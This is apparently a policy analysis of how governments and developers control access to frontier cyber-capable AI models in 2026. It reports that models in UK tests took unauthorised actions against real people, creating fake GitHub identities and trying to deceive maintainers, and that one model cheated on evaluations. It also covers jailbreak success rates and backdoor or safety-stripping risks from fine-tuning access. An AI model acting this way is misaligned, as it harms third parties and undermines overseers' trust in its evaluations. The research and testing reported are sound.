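The rules for the most powerful American models fill seven pages. The government told the nonprofit that disclosing them could cause "grave damage" to national security, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order had classified only the benchmarking process and the threshold. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds.

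Some secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile state could learn which skills the US government fears. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, observes that US export rules have for decades published thresholds, such as encryption key length, while keeping the assessment methods classified. A developer could check its own product against the threshold without learning how the government broke codes.

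De Mooy also finds nothing published on what happens when the 30 days run out or how a company could contest a decision. About 100 organisations had early access by August, but nobody outside the process could see why those had it and others did not.

### Whether this is licensing

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, calls the result a de facto licensing system for AI models. He makes the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where he works. He concedes that no single step created this system. But Commerce removed one company's models from the market, and two weeks later a rival accepted limits it disliked. He thinks companies will read the June directive as a threat behind every later request.

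The order's critics on the right reached much the same conclusion. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the testing programme a de facto involuntary approval system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted by Nolan, expected something more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's rules. Because these critics want different remedies, their agreement about the facts is stronger evidence than agreement among allies would be.

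The description was literally true for 18 days in June, at least for exports, because Lutnick's letter withdrew a licence requirement that had been in place. The records listed in October are also hard to reconcile with the official's statement that no permission is required or granted. They identify partners "cleared" for access before release, and the government said the names came from confidential customer lists it had received. Apparently, developers propose customers and the government clears them. The latest record dates from ten weeks after GPT-5.6 went on general sale, so the practice did not end with that model.

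The case is weaker for general release. The White House denies having any veto, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tested that denial in June by refusing a request. Both companies have since released stronger models to the public. The government may have no veto, or it may have one and have been satisfied each time. Outsiders would be unable to tell which.

So "licensing" fits the choice of early partners well and the public launch less certainly. A developer also has less security than a licence would give it, because a licence holder can normally rely on the licence until the authority revokes it by a known procedure. Anthropic had let the government attack Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before the launch, but this did not protect the company three days afterwards.

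The legal footing is also doubtful. An administration would need an existing or new statute to create a mandatory licensing scheme, according to Just Security. The June directive used export law, which an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues is a strained fit. Anthropic had not sent its weights abroad, and treating access to the model as an export of whatever it might write conflicts with the Commerce Department's position that potential access to something that doesn't exist yet is not a release. Commerce could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights.

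A court might still have upheld the directive, because judges often defer to the government on national security. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, so the question remains open. RUSI adds that companies that bargain separately are easier to pressure.

Other critics think the order is too weak. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* supports the benchmark because a government would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous if it wanted to make reviews compulsory. It argues that the mistake was to create the benchmark and then renounce the power to use it. Conner, too, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he worries that the same secret discretion would let a president give one party's national committee early access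 to a model before an election and refuse it to the other's.

### The government's part in Anthropic's highest tier

Since October, the US government has also worked with Anthropic to assess every new applicant for Specialized Access, the company's tier for authorised attacks on critical infrastructure. These applicants want to use a model that others already have, whereas the executive order provides for choosing partners who get a covered model early.

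An advantage of a joint review is that the government may know whether a firm is a front for a foreign intelligence service, which Anthropic cannot tell from the firm's contracts and certificates. The government may also know whether testing a particular network would interfere with an investigation or a military system. For the few dozen or few hundred organisations that do this work, a slow check with access to secret information is probably better than a fast one without it.

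The review is less suitable for foreign organisations. A German grid operator that wants its attack team to use Mythos on its own network would have to pass a review in which the US government takes part, and might have to tell a foreign state which of its systems it considers worth attacking. The German government has no corresponding role, although it would have to deal with any blackout a test caused. Members of Project Glasswing avoid this problem for now because Anthropic admitted them without a new review.

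A rejected applicant may also struggle to learn who made the decision. If the government objects because of secret intelligence, Anthropic may be unable to give the reason. An honest firm whose director has the same name as somebody on a watch list could keep reapplying without ever discovering the mistake.

### Testing by agreement and testing by law

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had been testing new models for almost two years when Trump signed the order. OpenAI and Anthropic have given it models before release since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in 2026, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. CAISI has no statutory power to delay or block a model, or to publish what it finds. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, saw this lack of power as a strength, because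 developers could warn the government about new capabilities a few weeks early without a new law or regulator.

The order shifted power towards the security agencies. The NSA's director decides what is covered, and CAISI's parent body is only consulted. De Mooy writes that, days after the signing, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports of its assessments. Tech Jacks Solutions points out that companies buying the models are not parties to CAISI's agreements and do not receive its findings.

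The UK AI Security Institute also tests by agreement. It took part in work on Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and in July it evaluated Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cyber filters switched off. Nolan reported that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during those tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to deceive the people who maintain real software. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, and it is now building network controls and live monitoring.

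Government testers, like developers, can therefore cause the harm they are trying to measure. A government that demands the least restricted version of a model needs a laboratory that can contain it safely. The institute at least told the public what had happened, which it might not have done if the review had been classified.

In the European Union, the right to test comes from a statute, the AI Act. RUSI contrasts the secret American threshold with the Act's Articles 91 and 92, which are public. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself, either if the documents are not enough to determine whether the developer is complying or to investigate a systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts and require access through an API or other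 technical means, including to source code. Each request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline.

These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Arrangement | Basis | Can the developer refuse? | What outsiders can read |
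|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | Agreements with companies | Yes | Little since June 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute testing | Agreements with companies | Yes | Some of the results |
| US framework for covered models | Executive order | Officially, yes | The order, but not the threshold or the framework |
| June directive | Export-control powers | No | Anthropic's account and parts of Lutnick's letter |
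| EU AI Office evaluation | Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act | No, on pain of a fine | The powers, conditions and penalties |

RUSI reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A developer can tell the British institute about an embarrassing weakness and expect help fixing it, but the same disclosure to the AI Office could become evidence in a case against the developer. Even if the AI Office compels a company to hand over every document it asks for, it may learn less than a tester the company trusts, although a tester who relies on trust has to stop asking when the company refuses.

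The EU can also limit access to models. Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This affects the whole European market at once, rather than particular customers chosen by officials.

### How allied countries fared

The EU can compel a developer to let it test models placed on the European market, but it cannot make a company offer a model there. This limit mattered a good deal in 2026. If OpenAI or Anthropic gives a new model only to American partners for its first few months, the AI Office may have little to inspect, and European banks and hospitals cannot use the model.

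In June, the directive made no exception for allied users. On its face, it covered a British government tester and a French hospital as well as a Russian spy. When the restrictions began to ease, a small group of American cybersecurity firms regained access to Mythos 5 first. GPT-5.6 went at first to a small set of US companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Everyone else waited until July, although nobody had accused them of misuse.

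The timing was awkward for Anthropic, which had announced wider access to Mythos on 2 June, partly to make amends with European organisations, according to RUSI. Trump signed the executive order the same day. In mid-June, European leaders met Trump, Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian, France, while Fable 5 was still switched off. They did not discuss the directive, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive. The practical result came from talks between Anthropic and the US government, which did not include the allies.

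It is still unclear whether an allied government can be a "trusted partner" under the August framework. When Axios asked, the EU declined to comment and the UK did not reply. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments at all. The British institute tested both models in July, so it had regained access soon after the restrictions ended, but officials had not yet finished the framework. British testers may have kept their access since then even if British companies have not gained any.

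These events strengthened the case for what governments call AI sovereignty, meaning models and computing power that a foreign state cannot switch off. The European Commission has announced measures that include support for open-source tools and for the infrastructure behind advanced models. In Britain, a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. RUSI also points to regional models such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia. The June directive cannot explain all of these efforts, since Chile's president announced Latam-GPT in February, but it gave their supporters a real example of the risk.

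A sovereign model can replace Mythos only if it is nearly as good, and most countries cannot build one that good. Downloading an open-weight model is far cheaper. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A country that does this gets a somewhat weaker model, but one that the US government cannot withdraw. US restrictions meant to keep capabilities from China may therefore win customers for Chinese developers.

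Companies can offer foreign customers some reassurance, as Microsoft did after the US tariffs of April 2025, when it promised Europeans that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. Anthropic complied with its order within hours and argued afterwards. It had little choice, since breaking export law can be a crime, and a promise to sue would not have kept Fable 5 running during the case. A second supplier, preferably one outside the same government's reach, would have protected a hospital in Lyon that had built the model into its work better than such a promise in June.

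## What fragmentation is and whether it does harm

A hospital with two AI suppliers is harder to cut off from AI than a hospital with one, but it must satisfy two sets of access rules. Critics often call such rules both fragmented and ad hoc, although these are different faults.

Access rules are fragmented when they differ between developers, so that the same applicant gets different answers from different companies. They are ad hoc when a developer doesn't publish them, keeps changing them, or decides case by case.

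Rules can be fragmented without being ad hoc. A security team that wants fewer refusals from the newest models needs Anthropic's lowest tier but OpenAI's Red tier. Both companies publish this, so the team can find out which tier it needs by reading two web pages. The US framework of August 2026, by contrast, applies one set of rules to every developer of the closed models it covers, but it is ad hoc because the government keeps the threshold secret and clears early customers without published criteria.

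A testing firm with mainly military customers is affected by both faults, because OpenAI and Anthropic treat it differently and each decides partly case by case. The EU AI Office's powers to inspect models have neither fault, because they are public and apply to every developer of a general-purpose model.

A single developer can stop making ad hoc decisions about access by publishing its criteria and following them. Ending fragmentation requires rival developers to agree on common rules or a law to impose them, and those rules could still be secret.

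### The case that separate rules do harm

Two 2026 publications make most of the case. Hurel, in a commentary for RUSI, complains of both faults and looks mainly at relations between developers and governments. Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues, writing for Aspen Digital, look at companies that run critical infrastructure. They want public rules for early access to models with advanced cyber skills, which they call "Responsible Advanced Access".

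All four authors work for Comcast, the American cable and internet company, which would be an obvious user of such models. They propose to judge eligibility partly by whether an organisation's disruption would harm national security, the economy or public safety, a test that a large network operator would easily meet. Comcast's interest is a reason to look closely at their claims about who needs access, but it doesn't make the claims wrong. Network operators also know things about their networks that AI developers don't.

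Their first complaint is that developers leave whole sectors uncovered. Communications, energy, industrial control and finance each depend on different software and hardware, and no single company can see all of them. If a developer picks partners from the organisations it already knows, parts of the infrastructure may stay exposed until similar capabilities become widely available. Anthropic's conduct supports this, since it announced that it would add more utilities and healthcare organisations to Project Glasswing when the project had been running for eight weeks.

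But a gap of this kind arises because one developer's list is too short, and it would exist even if there were only one developer. Several companies choosing separately should reach more sectors, as long as they don't all pick the same well-known organisations. OpenAI, for instance, has aimed subsidies at local governments and community banks. Nobody has the job of looking at all the lists together and noticing if, for example, no railway signalling company is on any of them. Neither Hurel nor the Comcast paper counts the sectors left out, so the size of the gap is unknown.

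The Comcast paper also argues that selective access distorts competition. A firm that a developer turns away has to guess whether the reason was risk, relevance or relationships, while a favoured rival can use the capability to win customers. Hurel makes a similar point about AI companies, which may be able to use a close relationship with the US government as a selling point in later contracts.

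Some firms clearly think that access attracts customers, because they advertise it, as Secure.com did. It is harder to say whether any firm has lost business for lack of access, and neither publication names one that did. Competitors also get part of the benefit. If one bank's team finds a flaw in a widely used database and the maker repairs it, every bank that installs the update is safer. Lack of access should harm security firms most, because they sell the work that the models speed up.

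This harm comes mostly from ad hoc decisions. Differences between developers reduce it, because a testing firm that Anthropic rejects can still apply to OpenAI. If both companies used the same rule and the firm failed it, the firm would lose out to its rival at both, though it would at least know why.

Hurel also argues that gatekeeping shuts out every country except the United States. That was close to true of new models in June, but it is not true of all access schemes, since OpenAI has opened its biology programme to organisations worldwide and British officials tested both restricted models in July. But the cause in June was the directive issued that month and the White House's request to OpenAI, which produced much the same result at two companies with different rules. A common standard written in Washington might exclude foreigners more thoroughly than the present mixture does, because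 they could not turn to a second developer with a different policy. Hurel sees this danger and wants standards that other countries can adapt and use.

Hurel thinks the most serious risk is "capture", meaning that governments shape what the companies offer. Without a common standard, each company negotiates alone under government pressure. A company that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply chain risk cannot realistically refuse a nominally voluntary request. She expects a shared standard to give companies something to cite when they resist the pressure, but not to remove it.

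This account fits the events of June well, when Anthropic bargained alone for its models and OpenAI, under a separate request, accepted limits it disliked. It fits August less well, because officials then presented a single framework to the main developers, who reportedly agreed to it, though outsiders still can't read it. A shared rule doesn't protect companies from the government if the government wrote it. Hurel's argument therefore works only for a standard that the industry and several governments have settled before the next confrontation. She also acknowledges that the companies want national security contracts and so have a reason to give way.

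Speed without coordination, another complaint in the Comcast paper, is the clearest case of harm from fragmentation itself. Developers may release capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's partners scan the same open-source projects, a volunteer maintainer may receive two reports of the same flaw, in different formats and with different deadlines, from teams that don't know of each other. Publishing each developer's entry criteria would not prevent this.

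### What the history of software flaws suggests

The Comcast paper bases much of its case on a comparison with coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a person who finds a software flaw reports it privately and gives the maker time to fix it before telling the public. Before this practice developed, there were no consistent rules. Researchers sometimes published flaws at once, makers sometimes denied them, and some companies treated the researchers as criminals. A coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University began to change this in the late 1980s. Other response teams followed, then an international forum of such teams, and eventually an international standard. According to the paper, the shared norms sped up security work because discoveries led to repairs instead of quarrels.

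The comparison with vulnerability disclosure supports the point that a public procedure need not reveal dangerous details, but it is a weaker argument for a common rule now. According to the paper itself, people tried out the practice for years before anyone wrote it into a standard. Disclosure also concerns a single flaw, which loses most of its value once people install the fix. A model that can find flaws stays valuable, so a wrong decision about who gets it has longer-lasting effects.

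### The case for letting developers differ

A developer knows its own models better than anyone else. It has seen where its safeguards fail, which requests its filters wrongly block, and how people have tried to abuse its accounts. A rule requiring developers to turn filters off for verified users would have changed little for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training still made it refuse advanced requests, but a lot for a model whose safeguards were mostly filters.

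Models also differ in how much harm they could do. Vetting strict enough for GPT-6 Cyber would waste time if applied to a model with an apprentice's skills. Supporters of a common rule can reply that it could require stricter checks for models that test as more capable. That is a fair reply when the measurements are reliable, but often they aren't. METR, for example, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests.

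Fragmentation is also useful while nobody knows which arrangement is best, because developers can try several. OpenAI's decision to keep relaxed access to its newest models for Red will look needlessly hard on independent researchers if the safeguards in Anthropic's lowest tier hold, and prudent if they fail. A standard adopted in August would have imposed one arrangement and probably got some of it wrong. However, outsiders can learn from the results only if the companies publish them, including figures such as how many approved users they later removed for abuse, and neither scheme commits its developer to doing so.

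A common rule can also let developers act as a cartel. Rivals who agree on whom to refuse could use the agreement against a customer who plans to compete with them, or set requirements so expensive that only large firms can meet them. They might do this without meaning harm, because the people who draft such rules tend to come from companies that can afford to send someone to the meetings.

A shared verification service can become a bottleneck. The approved users who lost access to Daybreak Blue in August could still apply to Anthropic. If both companies had relied on one service, OpenAI's technical fault would have locked these users out of both. A shared queue would also have spread December's delays in Anthropic's Red Team reviews to every developer. A single body would hold everyone's passports and test reports, making it an attractive target for data theft, and it would give a government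 one place to apply pressure.

These arguments are strong against a single gatekeeper but much weaker against publishing criteria. A developer's knowledge of its own model doesn't justify hiding what counts as evidence or refusing people without explanation. Hurel accepts that there are reasonable grounds for graded release, including vetting experts and controlling the setting in which they work. She also concedes that standards bodies are slow, and would start with modest disclosure rules.

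### Four checks or one

Some of the disagreement is about arithmetic. Suppose four developers each run a check that stops 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 8% of honest ones, as in the earlier worked example. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the four checks are independent, so failing one does not change an applicant's chance of failing the next.

A malicious applicant who tries all four has about a 66% chance of being rejected by every one (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and so about a 34% chance of getting into at least one. With one shared check, the chance of getting in is 10%, but an applicant who passes gets access to all four.

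| Outcome | Four independent checks | One shared check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious applicant gets in somewhere | 34% | 10% |
| Malicious applicant gets in everywhere | 0.01% | 10% |
| Honest applicant refused at least once | 28% | 8% |
| Honest applicant refused everywhere | 0.004% | 8% |

One capable model is probably enough for most attacks, and separate checks make a malicious applicant more than three times as likely to get into at least one developer's scheme. If harm were instead proportional to the number of models an attacker could use, fragmentation would make no difference, because a malicious applicant gets into an average of 0.4 of the four developers' schemes under either arrangement.

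One model is enough for most honest work too. In the earlier pool of 10,000 applicants, 50 of them malicious, four separate checks give about 17 malicious people access to at least one model and leave, on average, fewer than one honest person with no access. One shared check lets in 5 malicious people and shuts out 796 honest ones. The shared check therefore keeps out 12 more malicious people but also nearly 800 more honest ones, which is worthwhile only if a malicious user does more than about 65 times as much harm as an honest user does good. That ratio is surely lower for code review and surely higher for help with an epidemic pathogen, so separate checks could be better in one field and a shared check in another.

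The assumption that the checks are independent is weak, because OpenAI and Anthropic ask for similar documents, and a forged passport that satisfies one company may well satisfy the other. If all four checks gave the same result for every applicant, they would have the same effect as one.

Reality probably lies in between, in a way that favours skilled attackers. Suppose that 5 of the 50 malicious applicants are professionals who pass any check 55% of the time, while the other 45 pass only 5% of the time. Each check still stops 90% of malicious applicants overall. If applicants can try four checks, the professionals, whom developers most want to stop, each have a 96% chance of passing at least one, up from 55% with a single check. An amateur's chance rises from 5% to about 19%.

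Honest applicants gain less from repeated attempts than the table suggests, because some of them fail for reasons that apply at more than one developer. The independent bug hunter among the four applicants cannot reach the more permissive tiers at either company. Someone whose country's documents Persona can't read would have the same trouble with any developer that used it.

Coordination has two further advantages. First, it could prevent one lax developer from undermining the others' screening. If four developers each stop 90% of malicious applicants, an applicant has a 34% chance of getting in somewhere, but if one of the four stops only half, the chance rises to 64%. Second, a shared system could close all of a malicious user's accounts at once, whereas a ban by one developer leaves the user free to carry on elsewhere. Developers could gain both advantages without deciding jointly whom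 to admit, by agreeing a minimum standard for screening and warning each other about users they ban.

### Whether open-weight models make tiers pointless

Anyone can get an open-weight model without passing a check. If open-weight models are as good as the restricted ones, neither four separate checks nor one shared check can keep a capability from anybody, and fragmentation affects only the amount of paperwork. Whether this objection succeeds depends on how far open-weight models lag in cyber skills and on what defenders do before they catch up.

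In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag between open-weight and closed models. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works, and had them attack practice networks. One network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The best open-weight model then available, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

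In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models on cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). GLM-5.3, released in August, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, which combines several cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores of 157 for GPT-5.4, 165 for Claude Mythos Preview and 171 for the best closed models in October, and warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

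The latest measurement, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot matched Mythos 5 on three new practice networks with stronger defences than the old ones. Neither model completed the hardest network.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model or models it was near | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
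| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, practice networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, combined index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, new practice networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 to 5 months |

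Epoch's own figure is longer than the one in the table because it counts back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already about two months old. Comparing release dates, as the table does, is better for measuring how quickly a new capability spreads, while counting back from today is better for measuring how far ahead approved users are now.

An average lag can hide a large difference in the most dangerous skills. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Moonshot's current model, on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the worst outcome for a victim, while the leading closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading models step 28.5.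 Three months later Moonshot released the model that matched Mythos 5, so this lead did not last long.

The lag may be even shorter for general skills. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind.

Safeguards on open-weight models do little to make up for the missing checks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but British testers had similar results with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the testers' tasks and that each successful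 attack cost about $42.

So tiers no longer keep Mythos 5's level of skill, as far as these tests measure it, from anyone who can afford the computing power. They still restrict newer capabilities, such as those of GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November (*GPT‑6 Cyber*), the same week Moonshot was due to publish its weights. In effect, tiers give the people admitted to them a lead of several months, which moves forward as developers add capabilities.

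### What defenders can do with a few months

Fasano and colleagues credit the limited release of Mythos Preview with the discovery of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. The figure does not show how many fixes have been installed.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe experiments at Epoch AI in which they gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the flaws they addressed and built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a particular web page. The attack worked on six recent releases. A fix made in May, before GLM-5.3 existed, carried less of this risk than the same fix made in September. Early access is therefore most useful to those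 who can find flaws, fix them and deliver the fixes before others get the model, and it could backfire on software whose users update slowly.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the delay prevents a catastrophe. In early October he argued that if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, attacks would have increased but the world would have been more or less fine. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software, which people called "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his view, though nervously, and grants that "fine" understates the cost and turbulence of the repairs. He points out that finding a flaw is only one of several steps in an attack. The Firefox attack, for example, works only if the victim visits the attacker's page.

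Lambert describes a leak as an acceleration of risk, which a delay would counteract. If he is right, tiers have a modest benefit that justifies modest checks. The October wave isn't enough to settle the matter, because successful defenders would also produce a surge of disclosed flaws.

Open-weight models help defenders as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. For tiered access, the main consequence is that wrongly refusing a researcher does less harm than it used to, since the researcher can download something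 almost as good, but correct refusals also prevent less harm. As the lag between open-weight and frontier models shrinks, vetting matters less, yet it still requires as much staff time, delay and personal data.

### Moonshot's attempt to trim its own model

The lag also depends on what the makers of open-weight models choose to publish. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting security flaws (Maier, 2026). It traced the skill to security content in the general training data and to security exercises in the later stage of training, when a model learns by trial and error. Before release, Moonshot removed both from the training and kept ordinary programming tasks.

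It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. A model got the source code, a short hint and three attempts to run code of its own choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
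|---|---:|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still performed far better than its predecessor. Much of the skill evidently comes from learning to program well, which no developer will remove. The result weakens the case that filtering data can make strong open-weight models harmless in cybersecurity. It is only weak evidence about biology, where knowledge of particular pathogens may be easier to separate from general skill.

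Moonshot's more modest stated aim was that open weights shouldn't extend the absolute limit of cyber capability. It says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If other developers adopted that principle, approved users would keep a lead of at least a few months. But the principle is voluntary, and a closed model counts as public even if the public can use only a version that blocks most cyber work. In June, outsiders could get Mythos 5's skills only after vetting, but by November the weights of an equally skilled model were available to everyone.

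Law may restrict such releases more than voluntary principles do. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report, says that in October China proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malicious software or find flaws automatically. It is unclear from the account whether these controls would cover the weights of a general model such as Kimi.

With a lead this short, organisations that are selected late or not at all lose much or all of the head start. GLM-5.3 arrived in August, roughly four months after Mythos Preview, with a somewhat lower score. The organisations that Anthropic added to Glasswing on 2 June had already missed eight weeks of that period. A water company still waiting to be selected in August had missed nearly all of it, whether the cause was a fragmented system, an ad hoc one or an ordinary queue.

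## Proposals for shared criteria and procedures

A water company that loses its head start in a queue would gain little from a standard that takes three years to write. It might gain more from a page of published entry rules, which a developer could write in a week. The proposals differ mainly in how many decisions they would take away from individual developers:

| What developers would share | What each would still decide alone | Position in late 2026 |
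|---|---|---|
| Words for kinds and levels of access | Everything else | Proposed |
| A duty to publish entry criteria | What the criteria are | Proposed; Anthropic publishes many of its own, OpenAI fewer |
| Capability tests that trigger restrictions | Whom to admit | Six companies have similar thresholds but no common test |
| Credentials | How much weight a credential gets | Anthropic accepts some outside accreditations |
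| An appeal | The first decision | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers one |
| A decision-maker | Products and prices | Proposed; US officials already clear some early customers |

Some of these steps depend on earlier ones. For example, an appeal panel can't judge whether a developer applied its criteria fairly if the developer never published them.

### Common words and the RUSI matrix

Hurel, who provides much of the argument for a standard, has also worked on the vocabulary for one. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) presents a RUSI taskforce's work on how developers can give independent evaluators access to their models without losing control of them. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and developers' staff.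 Google, one of the companies that would have to grant this access, supported the project. The work covers only closed models and non-government evaluators, so it doesn't apply to penetration testers, biologists or official testers.

The taskforce's Access–Risk Matrix has eight rows, one for each kind of access, from sending queries to reaching the computers that run the model. Seven columns cover security risks, and an eighth covers weaponisation, the harm that may result from those risks. The summary gives six kinds of access and the text gives seven, partly because an earlier table combines training data with evaluation results.

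A high rating means the access is the main route to the risk and an attack would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access makes an attack noticeably easier, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. Hurel and colleagues assigned the ratings, which they call indicative, using published research, known incidents and the experts' judgement.

One row covers "write" access, which lets an evaluator change a model's internals, for example by fine-tuning it:

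| Risk | Rating | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | Someone copies the weights with the safety training removed |
| Reconstruction of its capabilities | Not applicable | |
| Manipulation of the model | High | Someone plants a backdoor |
| Bypass of safeguards | High | Fine-tuning strips out the safety training |
| Weaponisation | High | Someone triggers the backdoor to do harm |
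| Accidental exposure | Medium | An experimental change has unforeseen effects |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | A thief uses the login to gain wider privileges |
| Access that outlasts its purpose | High | Someone keeps changing the model after the test ends |

An evaluator might ask to fine-tune a model on solved hacking exercises, to draw out skills that ordinary prompts miss. The developer would find four high ratings in the matrix row for this request and look up the recommended precautions, which include a sealed environment for fine-tuning, logins that expire automatically and a checklist for ending access. However, the list has no entry for manipulation, one of the four risks rated high, though it has one for every other risk in the matrix.

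The row also covers requests with very different risks. If the evaluator fine-tunes an isolated copy that the developer later deletes, a backdoor never reaches customers. Changing the model that customers use would affect all of them, but evaluators rarely need to do that. A developer that relied on the rating alone might refuse a fairly safe request.

The ratings measure how much a kind of access helps an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do, so adding them up would be a mistake. The overall ranking is also debatable. Hurel and colleagues name queries and evaluation results as the least risky kinds of access, but only the configuration row, which includes system prompts, has no high rating. Unlike Kembery and Reed's matrix, this one omits the benefits of access, so a developer that used it alone would see only reasons to refuse.

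The taskforce wants progress on three "pillars". The first is common language. Developers, evaluators and policymakers would adopt one set of access levels, such as Charnock and colleagues' three levels, and agree which level each type of test needs. The second is common practice. Evaluators would request only the access a test requires, developers would build environments that make it hard to extract anything else, and both would plan for leaks and dangerous discoveries. The third is learning from experience, by collecting data on real incidents and revising the matrix as evidence accumulates.

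Each developer would still decide whom to admit. Hurel and colleagues do not set a standard that would qualify an evaluator for access, and they do not define "sufficient access". An evaluator rejected by a developer would have no way to appeal. Access, risk and safeguards still had no shared working definitions when RUSI held an event on the subject on 12 May 2026, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*.

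The precautions would be hardest on small evaluators. They include a security assessment before access, staff screening and contract clauses against using the developer's intellectual property to compete with it. Those clauses could cause problems for a university that trains its own models, and might raise questions under competition law if every developer used them. Developers would be responsible for all the technical controls, which would reduce the burden on evaluators, but they would also log and review evaluators' sessions. An evaluator that wants to keep its test questions private would need limits on this monitoring.

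### Publishing the criteria first

In the RUSI commentary, Hurel proposes starting with minimum disclosure because formal standards take years. Developers and governments would agree on a vocabulary and publish what triggers a model review and what an organisation must do to count as trusted. Formal standards would follow, written so that other countries could adapt them.

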